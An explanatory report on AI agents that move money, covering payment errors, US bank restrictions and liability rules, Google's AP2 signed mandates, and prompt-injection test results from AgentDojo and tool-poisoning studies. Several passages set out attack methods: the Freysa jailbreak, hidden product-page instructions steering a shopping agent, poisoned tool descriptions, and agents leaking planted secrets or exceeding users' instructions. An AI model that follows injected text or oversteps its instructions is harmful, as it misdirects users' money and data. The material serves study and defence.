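The supplier's altered e-mail changes only the account number in the payment call. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account number before the customer approves a transfer. The `send_payment` tool in the example has no field for a name, so the bank could not make this comparison. Even with a name, the check works best when a person sees a mismatch warning and phones the supplier. An agent may treat the warning as ordinary tool output and proceed with the payment.

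An agent can send the wrong amount even when no attacker is involved. A German invoice for €1,200 might show "1.200,00", which a program that expects English notation could misread as €1.20. A model could also add a zero and try to send €12,000. A limit of €2,000 per payment would stop that transfer, but it would allow ten separate transfers of €1,200 unless the bank also set a daily limit.

A lost connection can cause a double payment. Suppose the bank sends the €1,200, but the connection fails before the bank's confirmation arrives. The application then reports a time-out to the model, just as it might if the payment had not gone through. If the model repeats the request, the supplier may get €2,400.

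The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that stays the same each time the sender retries a payment. (An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.) With a key, the arguments might look like this:

```json
{
  "to_account": "(the supplier's account number)",
  "amount": 1200,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "reference": "Invoice 4417",
  "idempotency_key": "invoice-4417-payment-1"
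}
```

The key prevents a second payment as follows:

1. The application creates the key and saves it before the first attempt.
2. The bank checks whether it has seen the key before. If not, it records the key and makes the payment.
3. After the time-out, the application sends the same arguments with the same key. The bank finds the key in its records and returns the original result without paying again.
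4. If the key arrives with a different amount or account number, the bank rejects the call.

This fails if the model makes up a new key for the retry, because the bank then sees a new payment. It is safer for the application to create the key from something that doesn't change, such as the invoice number, though two instalments on the same invoice would need different keys. Some providers delete keys after about a day, so a model that found the same invoice a week later could pay it again. The firm therefore also needs its own record of paid invoices.

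An agent with read-only access to a firm's bank account can't make payments, but it can still leak the transaction history. That history shows what the firm pays its staff, who its customers are, and when it usually pays each supplier. A criminal could use those details to write a convincing false invoice, which someone at the firm might pay weeks later.

### Why fraud checks fit agents badly

Banks look for signs that the person using an account is not the customer. They may check whether the device is familiar, where it is, how quickly the person types, and whether the customer has paid this recipient before. At a conference in June 2026, two industry leaders warned that these fraud and identity controls weren't built for software acting as the customer, as Pape (2026) reports in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

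A bank may mistake an agent running in a distant data centre for a criminal with a stolen password, even when the agent is paying a bill the customer asked it to pay. An agent in the customer's own browser uses a familiar device from the usual location, so the bank may see nothing odd about a payment the customer never wanted. One-time codes don't reliably prevent such payments, because an agent that can read the customer's e-mail can read a code sent there.

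Better detection of agents would solve only part of this. Even if a bank knew that an agent had sent the €1,200, it would still need to know what the employee had asked for. Mills reports that many banks can't tell whether an agent's activity follows a user's instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes the same problem with shopping agents, where a bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Signed mandates are meant to give banks a record of what the user authorised.

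### Documented losses and demonstrations

In March 2025, AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency, lost 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. Its maintainer said an attacker had broken into the dashboard that controlled the agent and queued two replies that led it to send the money. The theft therefore did not depend on the agent reading a malicious document.

The case of Freysa, another crypto agent, is closer to prompt injection. Its developers told it never to release its funds and invited the public to pay for chances to get it to do so. In November 2024, after 481 failed attempts, a player won about $47,000 by telling the model that its transfer function was meant for incoming money. Real money moved, but everyone who paid to play knew the rules, so this was a demonstration, not a theft. Tests such as AgentDojo's banking tasks use simulated accounts.

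The reports about US banks in October 2026 mostly concern access. Mills describes agents working inside customers' accounts, contacting call centres, and attempting actions that seemed independent of their users' instructions, but mentions no customer who lost money. The sources are anonymous, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. If banks can't see the instructions, it is also hard to tell whether an agent acted independently of them. For example, a customer who tells an agent to "sort out my bills" may have authorised a call to the bank without thinking of it.

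The lack of losses in these reports is only weak evidence that agents are safe. If a bank can't distinguish an agent from its customer, it may record a loss caused by an agent as an ordinary mistake or a stolen password.

### The restrictions of October 2026

Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse in September 2026. In one week that October, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said that outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). They still let authorised services read balances.

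Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to accounts or carry out transactions on its digital platforms. JPMorgan is keeping agents out while it develops tools to protect customers. Bank of America wants a person to approve any money that leaves an account, and is limiting agents until it has worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise.

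The banks were acting mainly on what they expected to happen, as agents didn't seem to be overwhelming them. PYMNTS reports that Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week, which is few for a brokerage with tens of millions of accounts. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, also said the number was "not many", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026).

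### Fraud, liability or deposits?

The banks' public explanation is that agents are dangerous and the law is unclear. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said letting in any outside agent was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". This worry is reasonable, because injected text can easily redirect a payment and it is hard for a bank to notice.

The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Many customers leave money in accounts that pay almost nothing, and an agent could move it to a better account with no effort from the customer. According to Albu, lenders themselves have told regulators that agents could do this. A report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, compares the average rate on US checking accounts, 0.1%, with the 3.3% to 5% that an agent could find elsewhere. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits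 that earn no interest. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings.

That figure is best read as an upper bound. Many customers, especially businesses, need the money in these accounts for bills and wages, so an agent couldn't move all of it. But even a much smaller shift would be expensive for banks, which use these cheap deposits to fund loans.

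The restrictions offer some evidence that fraud is not the banks' only concern. If it were, a bank could let an agent move money between a customer's own accounts, where a thief has little to gain, but a ban on all transfers blocks this too. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is building its own service for moving spare cash, called Smart Cash, and Schwab is introducing its own assistant, Charley. Wurster said that Schwab wants "control over authentication and the experience", and only authentication is about security.

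On the other hand, a bank that cared only about deposits would also have good reason to block read-only access, since an agent can use it to show customers how much interest they are missing. The big banks have mostly kept read-only access. Both explanations are probably true, and they are hard to separate because the same rule serves both purposes.

### Banks and payment firms that let agents in

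Some smaller US banks give agents access to accounts, as Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*. These banks have less to lose than large banks when deposits move, and may gain some of the money that leaves the large banks, so their decision to give access doesn't mean they have solved the security problem.

Holvi, an online bank for small businesses and the self-employed, announced an MCP server in November 2026 that will let assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude read a customer's balances and transactions. Customers can disconnect an assistant with one click. Agents will later be able to prepare payments too, but the customer will have to confirm each one, for example in Holvi's mobile app, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Holvi* (2026). At the firm in the example, someone would then see the account number and the amount before the €1,200 leaves. This check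 helps only if that person compares the account number with a source other than the e-mail.

In September 2026, the payments company Ant International launched an account that an agent can hold for a business. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that Ant verifies which agent is using the account and watches its transactions as they happen, and that the business can intervene. If a malicious prompt tricks the agent, or the agent misreads an instruction, Ant promises to cover the whole loss. The company said no competitor offered such a guarantee.

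This guarantee gives Ant a strong reason to limit what agents can do and to catch bad payments early. It doesn't show that such payments are rare, since a company can offer a guarantee to attract customers. Its value depends on how Ant decides disputes. If an agent pays a false invoice, Ant and the business may disagree about whether the agent was tricked or did exactly what the business asked.

Banning agents from making payments may also make accounts less secure. Customers who want an agent to pay their bills may give it their password if the bank offers nothing else, and a password allows far more than a token with a spending limit and a short list of payees. A ban works well only if the bank can detect agents that use a customer's login, and banks say they struggle to do this.

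### From blocking agents to assigning losses

In November, several US banks changed their terms so that customers bear the losses from agents they have given access to their accounts. According to Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, the banks are telling customers "they're on their own" if an agent makes a mistake or someone hacks it. PNC changed its terms on 18 November, and Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November.

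Citi's terms are the most detailed. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, a Korean news report by 송 (2026), describes a new clause on third-party agents. If a customer gives an agent their login, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised, even when it misunderstands or exceeds an instruction. Citi accepts no duty to check whether the agent's actions match what the customer asked for. If the login leaks from the agent to someone else, Citi treats that person's actions as authorised too. The clause does not apply where the law provides otherwise.

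Citi said it wanted customers to understand the risks of sharing their credentials. It seems fair to hold customers responsible for an agent they chose and the bank never approved. Holding them responsible is much harder to justify when a thief steals the login from the agent's maker, because customers have no practical way to inspect that company's security.

### US law for consumers

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, limits a customer's liability for *unauthorised* transfers, which are those that someone else initiates without actual authority and that don't benefit the customer. When a thief steals a customer's means of access, the customer is liable for at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the theft. Their liability can rise to $500 after that, and higher if they don't report a transfer within 60 days of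 the bank sending the statement that shows it.

The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person is no longer allowed to make transfers. The official interpretation adds that the consumer is fully liable even when that person exceeds their authority, and gives a family member and a co-worker as examples. 송 notes that the interpretation doesn't mention AI agents.

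It is unclear whether an agent counts as such a person. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A court could treat the company that runs the agent as the person with access. It could also treat the agent as the customer's own tool, which would mean the customer made the transfer and so authorised it. Under either view, the customer would probably bear the loss if the agent misread an instruction.

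It is less clear whether a payment was authorized when an attacker's text redirects it. The bank can argue that the customer gave the agent access and the agent exceeded its authority. The customer can reply that the attacker caused the transfer and never had anyone's permission. An industry source told Dunya News that transactions "cannot be deemed unauthorized" if the customer shared their credentials, but this overlooks the customer's argument and their right to withdraw permission by telling the bank.

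Citi's position looks weakest when a thief uses a login stolen from an agent's maker. The thief never received access from the customer, and the official interpretation doesn't let a bank increase a customer's liability because the customer was careless. The law behind Regulation E also prevents banks from using contracts to take away the rights it gives consumers. Citi's exception for applicable law may therefore matter most in the cases where its clause sounds harshest. According to 송, no court or regulator appears to have tested the question.

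A shopper whose agent bought the wrong thing may have better grounds for a dispute if the agent paid with a credit card rather than a debit card. US credit-card rules let a customer dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, while Regulation E has no equivalent right for debit cards. Neither set of rules was written with an agent's mistakes in mind.

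### US law for business payments

Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts. If the firm were American and paid its supplier by wire, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted, would apply. The first test under Article 4A is whether the firm authorised the payment under the ordinary law on acting for others. A firm that gave its assistant the power to pay invoices may struggle to deny that it authorised the payment.

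An unauthorised payment order can still bind the firm if the firm and the bank agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank followed it and acted in good faith. The firm isn't bound if it proves that the order came neither from someone it had trusted with payments nor from someone who got access through a source it controlled. That could be difficult to prove if the attacker worked through the firm's own assistant.

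Article 4A has a separate rule for mistakes such as payments to the wrong recipient, payments that are too large, and accidental duplicates. The firm doesn't bear the loss if it had agreed with the bank on a procedure for detecting such errors, it followed the procedure, and the bank would have caught the error by following it too. So an agreement that the bank will reject repeated idempotency keys could have legal as well as technical value. Without such a procedure, the firm usually has to try to recover the money from whoever received it.

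The payee's name on a wire offers less protection than a customer might expect. If the name and account number belong to different people, the recipient's bank can generally rely on the number unless it knows about the mismatch.

### Strong customer authentication in the EU

EU law requires banks to confirm most online payments with *strong customer authentication*. The customer must provide at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The approval must also be tied to the amount and payee. If the assistant changed €1,200 to €12,000 after the employee approved the payment, the approval would no longer be valid.

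This makes the EU's rules a better fit for agents than a password alone, because an agent can prepare the payment while a person approves the details. However, the approval covers only what the screen shows, so if the attacker's account number is already in the payment, the employee will be approving a payment to the attacker. The rules also have exceptions. For example, a bank may skip the extra step for payees on the customer's trusted list, though adding a payee to that list requires it.

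Under EU rules, a bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment, though the customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss. A customer who was grossly negligent can lose the whole amount, unless the bank failed to require strong authentication when it should have. The rules don't specify whether giving an agent a password and access to one-time codes is gross negligence. Businesses may have agreed to less protection, because the EU allows banks to change several of these rules in contracts with them.

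A bank that sends a payment to the account number its customer supplied has generally met its obligation, even if the number was wrong. But a euro-area bank that fails to carry out the required name check may have to refund the payment. The firm therefore has a reason to choose a payment tool that sends the supplier's name to the bank.

### What regulators have settled

Existing payment law applies to transfers that agents make, but regulators have said little about how it applies. 송 reported in November that no US government agency had taken a public position on the banks' new terms. According to Albu, the Federal Reserve declined to comment on its discussions with banks, though regulators had privately welcomed the restrictions. Officials also thought the law might need to be clearer about how customers authorise an agent and who is liable when something goes wrong.

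In December, regulators were examining the banks' liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) says the state is asking whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers. An inquiry could lead to new terms without settling who should bear the losses instead of customers.

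At an industry conference in November, an enforcement attorney from New York said AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS. These companies can improve their models and restrict what agents do, which neither a bank nor a customer can. But someone would still have to establish what the instructions were. The proposal also doesn't clearly cover the case of the altered e-mail, in which the assistant paid the invoice it was asked to pay but sent the money to the wrong account. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect such questions to test the limits of consumer protection law and say the disputes could end up in court.

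## What does a signed payment authorisation prove?

When an agent pays the wrong account, the bank often can't tell what the customer asked for. Google, the card networks and others want to solve this with a *mandate*, a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. A digital signature is a number that a program computes from a text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the text changes, so a valid signature shows that someone with access to the secret key signed exactly that text.

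### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The first version had three mandates. An *Intent Mandate* recorded what the user wanted, a *Cart Mandate* fixed the items and the price, and a *Payment Mandate* authorised the payment. The user signed all three, and the shop also signed the Cart Mandate.

Version 0.2 followed in April 2026 and added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away. Google announced the release in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* and handed the protocol to the alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards. The new version drops the Intent and Cart Mandates and has a *Checkout Mandate* for what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate for what it may pay. Either can be *open*, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to choose, or *closed*,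 covering one particular purchase.

| Mandate in version 0.2 | What it fixes | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Acceptable shops and items | The user | The shop |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | One finished cart | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The shop |
| Open Payment Mandate | Limits on the amount, the payee and the means of payment | The user | The user's wallet provider, the card network and the shop's payment processor |
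| Closed Payment Mandate | One amount to one payee for one cart | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The same companies |

If the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a cart at a shop. The shop signs the cart, including the items and the price.
2. The agent prepares the two closed mandates and passes them to a *trusted surface*, such as a screen in the user's wallet app. Ordinary code controls this screen, because a language model could misstate what the user is about to approve.
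3. The user reads the details and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface signs both mandates. Each contains a *hash* of the signed cart, a short fingerprint that changes if the cart does.
4. The wallet provider checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate against its cart, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that cart. Both return signed receipts.

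If the user will be absent at the time of purchase, the agent first repeats the task back to them, and they approve open mandates on the trusted surface. The agent later finds a cart, signs the closed mandates with its own key, and presents them with the open ones. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the agent's secret key.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to perform every check, even at a company that uses a language model to talk to agents. A checker must refuse a mandate that contains a limit it doesn't recognise. The shop can then ask the user to come back and approve the finished cart.

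### Running shoes for up to €120

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy running shoes for up to €120 from any of three shops, then goes to work. In simplified form, the open Payment Mandate might look like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 12000},
    {"type": "payment.allowed_payees", "allowed": ["(shop 1)", "(shop 2)", "(shop 3)"]},
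    {"type": "payment.reference", "conditional_transaction_id": "(hash of the open Checkout Mandate)"}
  ],
  "cnf": "(the agent's public key)",
  "exp": "(expiry time)"
}
```

The `vct` field gives the type of mandate, and the `payment.reference` limit ties the mandate to the matching Checkout Mandate. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the maximum in cents, although one of its examples gives "100.50", which looks like dollars. A wallet provider that read 12000 as euros would allow a payment of up to €12,000 instead of €120, and the signature would still be valid.

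The mandates catch some departures from the user's request and miss others:

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| The cart costs €150 | The wallet provider compares the amount with the limit and refuses |
| The cart comes from a fourth shop | The wallet provider doesn't find the shop on the list and refuses |
| Someone attaches the payment to a different cart | The hashes don't match, so the payment processor refuses |
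| The agent buys a pair at two of the shops, for €115 each | It depends on the agent's software and the wallet provider |
| The agent buys the worse of two permitted pairs, for €115 | Every check passes |

The fourth shop should refuse the order itself, because the Checkout Mandate also lists the permitted shops. A dishonest shop could skip that check, but the wallet provider compares the payee with its own list before it releases any money. The choice of shoe is less well protected. The Payment Mandate doesn't list items, so only the shop checks them before the sale. If one of the three shops accepted an order for the wrong product, the error might go unnoticed until a dispute, when someone compares both mandates with the receipts.

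Two pairs at €115 would cost €230, nearly twice what the user meant to spend. AP2 forbids the agent to use an open mandate for a second purchase unless it has a signed rejection of the first. But the agent's own software has to enforce this rule, and wallet providers and card networks "may" reject the duplicate but don't have to. A provider that records used mandates protects the user much better than one that trusts the agent to stop.

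Now suppose two pairs of shoes meet the request, a good one at €105 and a poor one at €115. Text on the poor pair's product page leads the agent to choose it. The price is below €120, the shop is on the list and all the signatures are valid, so the payment goes through and the user pays €10 more for a worse pair.

AP2 can't express a limit such as "the better shoe". Its two standard limits for a Checkout Mandate are a list of shops and a list of acceptable items, each with a product number and a title. The user could put only the good pair on the item list, but would then be choosing the shoes instead of the agent. If the agent draws up the list, the misleading product page can influence it before the user signs anything. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how the mandates fit into a related shopping protocol, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate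 as protecting the funds, so neither is meant to check that the purchase is a good one.

### Testing a shopping agent built on AP2

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested this weakness in January 2026. They built a shopping system with four agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and followed AP2's original procedure for a user who is present. In every trial the task was to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. All the data were synthetic. The researchers ran ten trials without an attack and ten with each of two attacks:

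| Condition | Outcome in ten trials |
|---|---|
| No attack | No irrelevant product ranked first |
| Instructions hidden in a product description | The attacker's product ranked first in all ten |
| A malicious user asks for other customers' data | The system disclosed such data in two |

In the attack on the ranking, the winning product clearly contradicted the user's request in six trials. In the other four, it partly matched the request, so the effect of the hidden text is harder to isolate. The attack influenced the agent before there was anything to sign, so it didn't need to break a signature.

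The study measured which product came first, not whether a purchase was completed. A user who is present can still see the cart and refuse it. That helps if the attacker's product is obviously wrong, but a user who relied on the agent to compare the shoes may not know that a better pair was available. If the user is absent, nobody looks at the cart before the agent pays.

Disclosing data is a different kind of failure. In one case, a user claimed to be someone else, and the system fetched that person's data without checking the claim. The fix is an identity check in ordinary code, as it is for a server that gives an agent more access than its user has. Mandates don't control who can read a customer database, so a system could leak data even when its purchases have valid signatures. The result is therefore stronger evidence about this implementation than about AP2's signatures.

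Ten trials also leave a lot of uncertainty. If each trial was independent, two disclosures in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. For the ranking attack, ten successes in ten suggest a true rate above roughly 70%, but only for this task, this model and these hand-written prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and a newer model might ignore the hidden text more often. Testing a single demonstration system is enough to show that an attack is possible, but not to estimate how often it would work against shopping agents in general.

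AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, part of version 0.2, covers the ranking attack without mentioning the study. It assumes that preventing prompt injection is "infeasible" and treats every language model as a potential attacker. To deal with poor choices, it relies on the shop's signature to protect the offer from changes and on the user's limits to keep the worst-case damage "strictly bounded".

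That is a sensible aim, and it makes the size of the limit important. In the shoe example, the user can lose at most €120 on one purchase, provided someone also blocks a second purchase. The shop's signature helps less, because it shows what the shop offered, and a shop can sign a product page with misleading text.

### What the user approved

AP2 requires the trusted surface to show the user the mandate, but the agent writes the mandate's content. If the agent has misunderstood the request, the user has to notice the mistake on the screen. A person who wanted trail shoes might approve a list of road shoes because the titles look similar. The mandate would be good evidence that the screen showed those titles and that the user approved them, but not that the user understood the difference.

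The signature may not come from the user's own key. Under AP2, the user can sign with a credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank, or the company that provides the agent can sign with its own key after the user consents on the company's screen. In the second case, a valid signature shows that the company vouches for the user's approval. A shop has to trust that the company asked for consent and that the agent can't reach the signing key. The company's word may be hard to accept in a dispute between the company and its customer.

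A signature shows that someone approved particular words or figures, but not that the person understood them or that the agent served the person's interest. It could still settle many ordinary disagreements. If the user claims to have set a limit of €100 and the signed mandate has a limit of €120, the shop doesn't need to rely on anyone's memory. The protocol leaves others to decide who pays for a wrong purchase.

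A mandate could also have helped with the firm's €1,200 invoice. If the employee had signed a mandate containing the supplier's account number from the firm's own records, the bank could have rejected the number in the altered e-mail. It wouldn't have helped if the assistant had filled in the mandate from that e-mail. AP2 was designed first for card payments to shops, and its standard payee entry has a name, an identifier and an optional website, so a bank transfer would need an extra field for the account number.

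### What other schemes bind

Other payment schemes use signatures or restricted tokens to tie different facts together:

| Scheme | What it ties together | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user's limits or approval, a cart and a payment | That the agent chose well |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | A payment token, one shop, a maximum amount and an expiry time | Why the agent chose this purchase |
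| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | A web request and an agent that Visa has approved | That the agent is following its user's instructions |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | The user's instructions and the agent's actions | That the instructions captured what the user meant |
| x402 | An amount, a recipient and a short period of time | That a person asked for the payment |

OpenAI and Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 for purchases inside ChatGPT. The shop receives a limited payment token instead of the user's card number. If a thief copied a token for €115 at one shop, they couldn't spend it at another or use it for €150. The token limits what a theft or mistake can cost, much as a prepaid voucher would, but it isn't designed to record the user's request. In June 2026, Visa and OpenAI formed a partnership for token payments by agents, as Pizzolato (2026) reports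 in *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*

Visa's protocol covers an earlier step, in which the agent signs its requests to a shop's website so that the shop can tell an approved shopping agent from an unknown program. This helps shops that would otherwise block all automated visitors. But an approved agent that has read a misleading product page still sends correctly signed requests.

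Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google, and Google describes it as a "tamper-proof log of user-authorized agent actions". It works with AP2, and both went to the FIDO Alliance at the same time. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, one of the alliance's working groups will review them and develop them further, so the details of either could change.

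x402 is for payments between machines, such as a fraction of a cent for one database query. It takes its name from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". A server answers a request with a price, and the agent signs a payment, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and sends the request again. The agent's wallet can do this thousands of times without a person seeing any of the payments. AP2's documentation includes a sample that combines the two, so that a user's signed limits can govern payments that x402 carries out.

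### Where the schemes stood in late 2026

Agents are already buying things for real customers. According to *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), Visa announced live transactions by agents in July, and Meta said that purchases through its Muse assistant averaged more than $200.

The rules for showing what those customers authorised are less settled. EMVCo, which maintains the specifications for chip cards, published a draft framework for card payments by agents for comment around the start of September. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the framework would let companies involved in a card payment look up what the customer had authorised.

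In September, Visa and Mastercard also released products for managing the risks of agents. They are working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol for establishing which agent is making a payment, according to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026). *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the aim is to simplify transactions for agent platforms and marketplaces while keeping safeguards in place.

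A shop may need to support several of these schemes for some time. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win and advises merchants not to wait for one. Supporting several could be expensive for small shops. It could also weaken the evidence if one company loses a user's limits when translating a mandate into another's format.

In September, Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, described the basic problem as unsolved. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he asks who or what is behind an agent's transaction and how anyone could confirm it. His organisation develops standards for this purpose, so he has a reason to stress the need for them, but the main proposals are still drafts, which supports his point.

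### The banks' principles of September 2026

In September 2026, large banks including Bank of America and Capital One published principles for purchases by agents. Payment companies were already pressing ahead with the technology, according to Pizzolato's *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (2026). PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that a group of six banks wants each purchase to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do.

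Such a record could cover more than an AP2 mandate does. The mandate begins with limits that the agent has already drawn up from the user's request. If the user asked for "comfortable shoes for a marathon" and the agent turned this into a list of twelve product numbers, the open and closed mandates would contain only the products' numbers and titles. A bank that also had the user's original words could check whether the list was a reasonable interpretation of the request.

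But a record of the original words would reveal more about the customer. A person shopping for shoes might tell an agent about an injury, a pregnancy or a tight budget. AP2 lists users' conversations with their agents among the information it is designed to protect, and shows each company only the parts of a mandate that it needs. The banks' proposal would help to detect an agent's misunderstandings, but would reduce this privacy. One compromise would be to store the conversation with the user or the agent's provider and disclose it only in a dispute. A hash in the mandate would then show that nobody had edited the conversation.

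Even the full conversation wouldn't reveal every reason for the agent's choice. In the example of the two shoes, the user's words and the final purchase would both look normal. An investigator would also need the product pages that the agent read, as they appeared at the time. The banks have noticed that customers have such doubts. A PYMNTS report on the principles is headlined *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

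## How often do attacks succeed, in tests and in practice?

Attack success rates published in 2026 range from 0% to nearly 100%. They depend on the model, on where the attacker's text appears, and on how many tries the attacker gets. A rate also means little unless the reader knows how the testers defined success.

### How a test works

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a test suite that researchers still use. It simulates four settings, each with its own tools and made-up data:

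| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Workspace (e-mail, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Each test case pairs one user task with one attacker's goal from the same setting, so banking has 16 × 9 = 144 cases. The banking tools let the agent make transactions and summarise statements, among other jobs. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill that is stored in a file, and the attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to another account. The case runs in three steps:

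1. The test program puts the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, and where the agent has to look to do its job.
2. The agent receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and works until it has finished.
3. Ordinary code compares the bank's records before and after. It checks whether the agent paid the bill and whether money went to the attacker.

Some other tests use a second language model to judge the outcome. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because injected text that misleads the agent might mislead the judge too.

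The suite reports the attack success rate and two measures of utility. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. *Utility under attack* is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker. An agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of 0%, but also a utility of 0%.

The suite has grown since 2024. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations of user tasks and attackers' goals.

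### AgentDojo's results, then and now

Even without an attacker, the models of 2024 completed less than 66% of the user tasks. GPT-4o, which Debenedetti and colleagues studied most closely, did what the attacker wanted in 47.7% of cases when the injected text correctly named both the user and the model. When the text gave the wrong name for the user, the rate was about 23%.

The success rate also varied with the attacker's goal. In the Slack setting, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because the attacker controlled much of the text the agent read there. One travel goal never succeeded. It required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and e-mail the user's personal information to the attacker, and the model often did only one of the two.

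An attack's success can depend heavily on where the attacker's text appears. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), a newer study using the suite, tested 13 models with a tool that the attacker controlled. The experiment changed only whether the text was in the tool's output or its description. Gemini 3 Flash followed the attacker 8.8% of the time when the text was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 showed the reverse pattern, at 54.9% for the output and 6.8% for the description.

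Gemini was safer than GPT-4.1 when the attack text was in tool outputs, but GPT-4.1 was safer when it was in tool descriptions. The 13 models form 78 pairs, and in 35 of them (44.9%) the safer model changed with the location of the text. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so a model's rank on one test was almost useless for predicting its rank on the other.

Most of the models had smaller gaps than these two. Testing only tool outputs understated a model's higher attack success rate by 9.1 percentage points on average, but the median was 1.4 points. The riskier location for each model was also fairly stable across the four settings, and results from three of them correctly predicted it in the fourth 76.9% of the time.

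Attacks through tool outputs succeeded 37.5% of the time on average across all the models and settings. Several of the 13 models were small or old, so this average is a poor guide to how often attacks succeed against the best models of 2026.

### Does the framework matter?

Developers usually build agents with a *framework*, a library that runs the agent's loop and passes messages between the model and its tools. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested whether the choice of framework affects an agent's safety. They ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 12 set-ups, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Eleven set-ups used a framework, and the twelfth called the model directly.

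In each run, the researchers connected the agent to a legitimate MCP server, with tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious one. They planted a secret in the agent's files and gave the agent a harmless task. They then examined the agent's tool calls and monitored their own web server, which stood in for the attacker's machine.

Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that gave a result. The researchers counted an attack as successful even if no secret reached their web server, and a secret did so in only 255 of the 2,113 successes (12.1%). Counting only those would lower the rate to 2.8%, but that figure understates the danger. In about half of the successes, the agent called one of the malicious server's own tools, which only recorded the call. A real attacker could have written a tool that completed the attack.

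The model made a far larger difference than the framework:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
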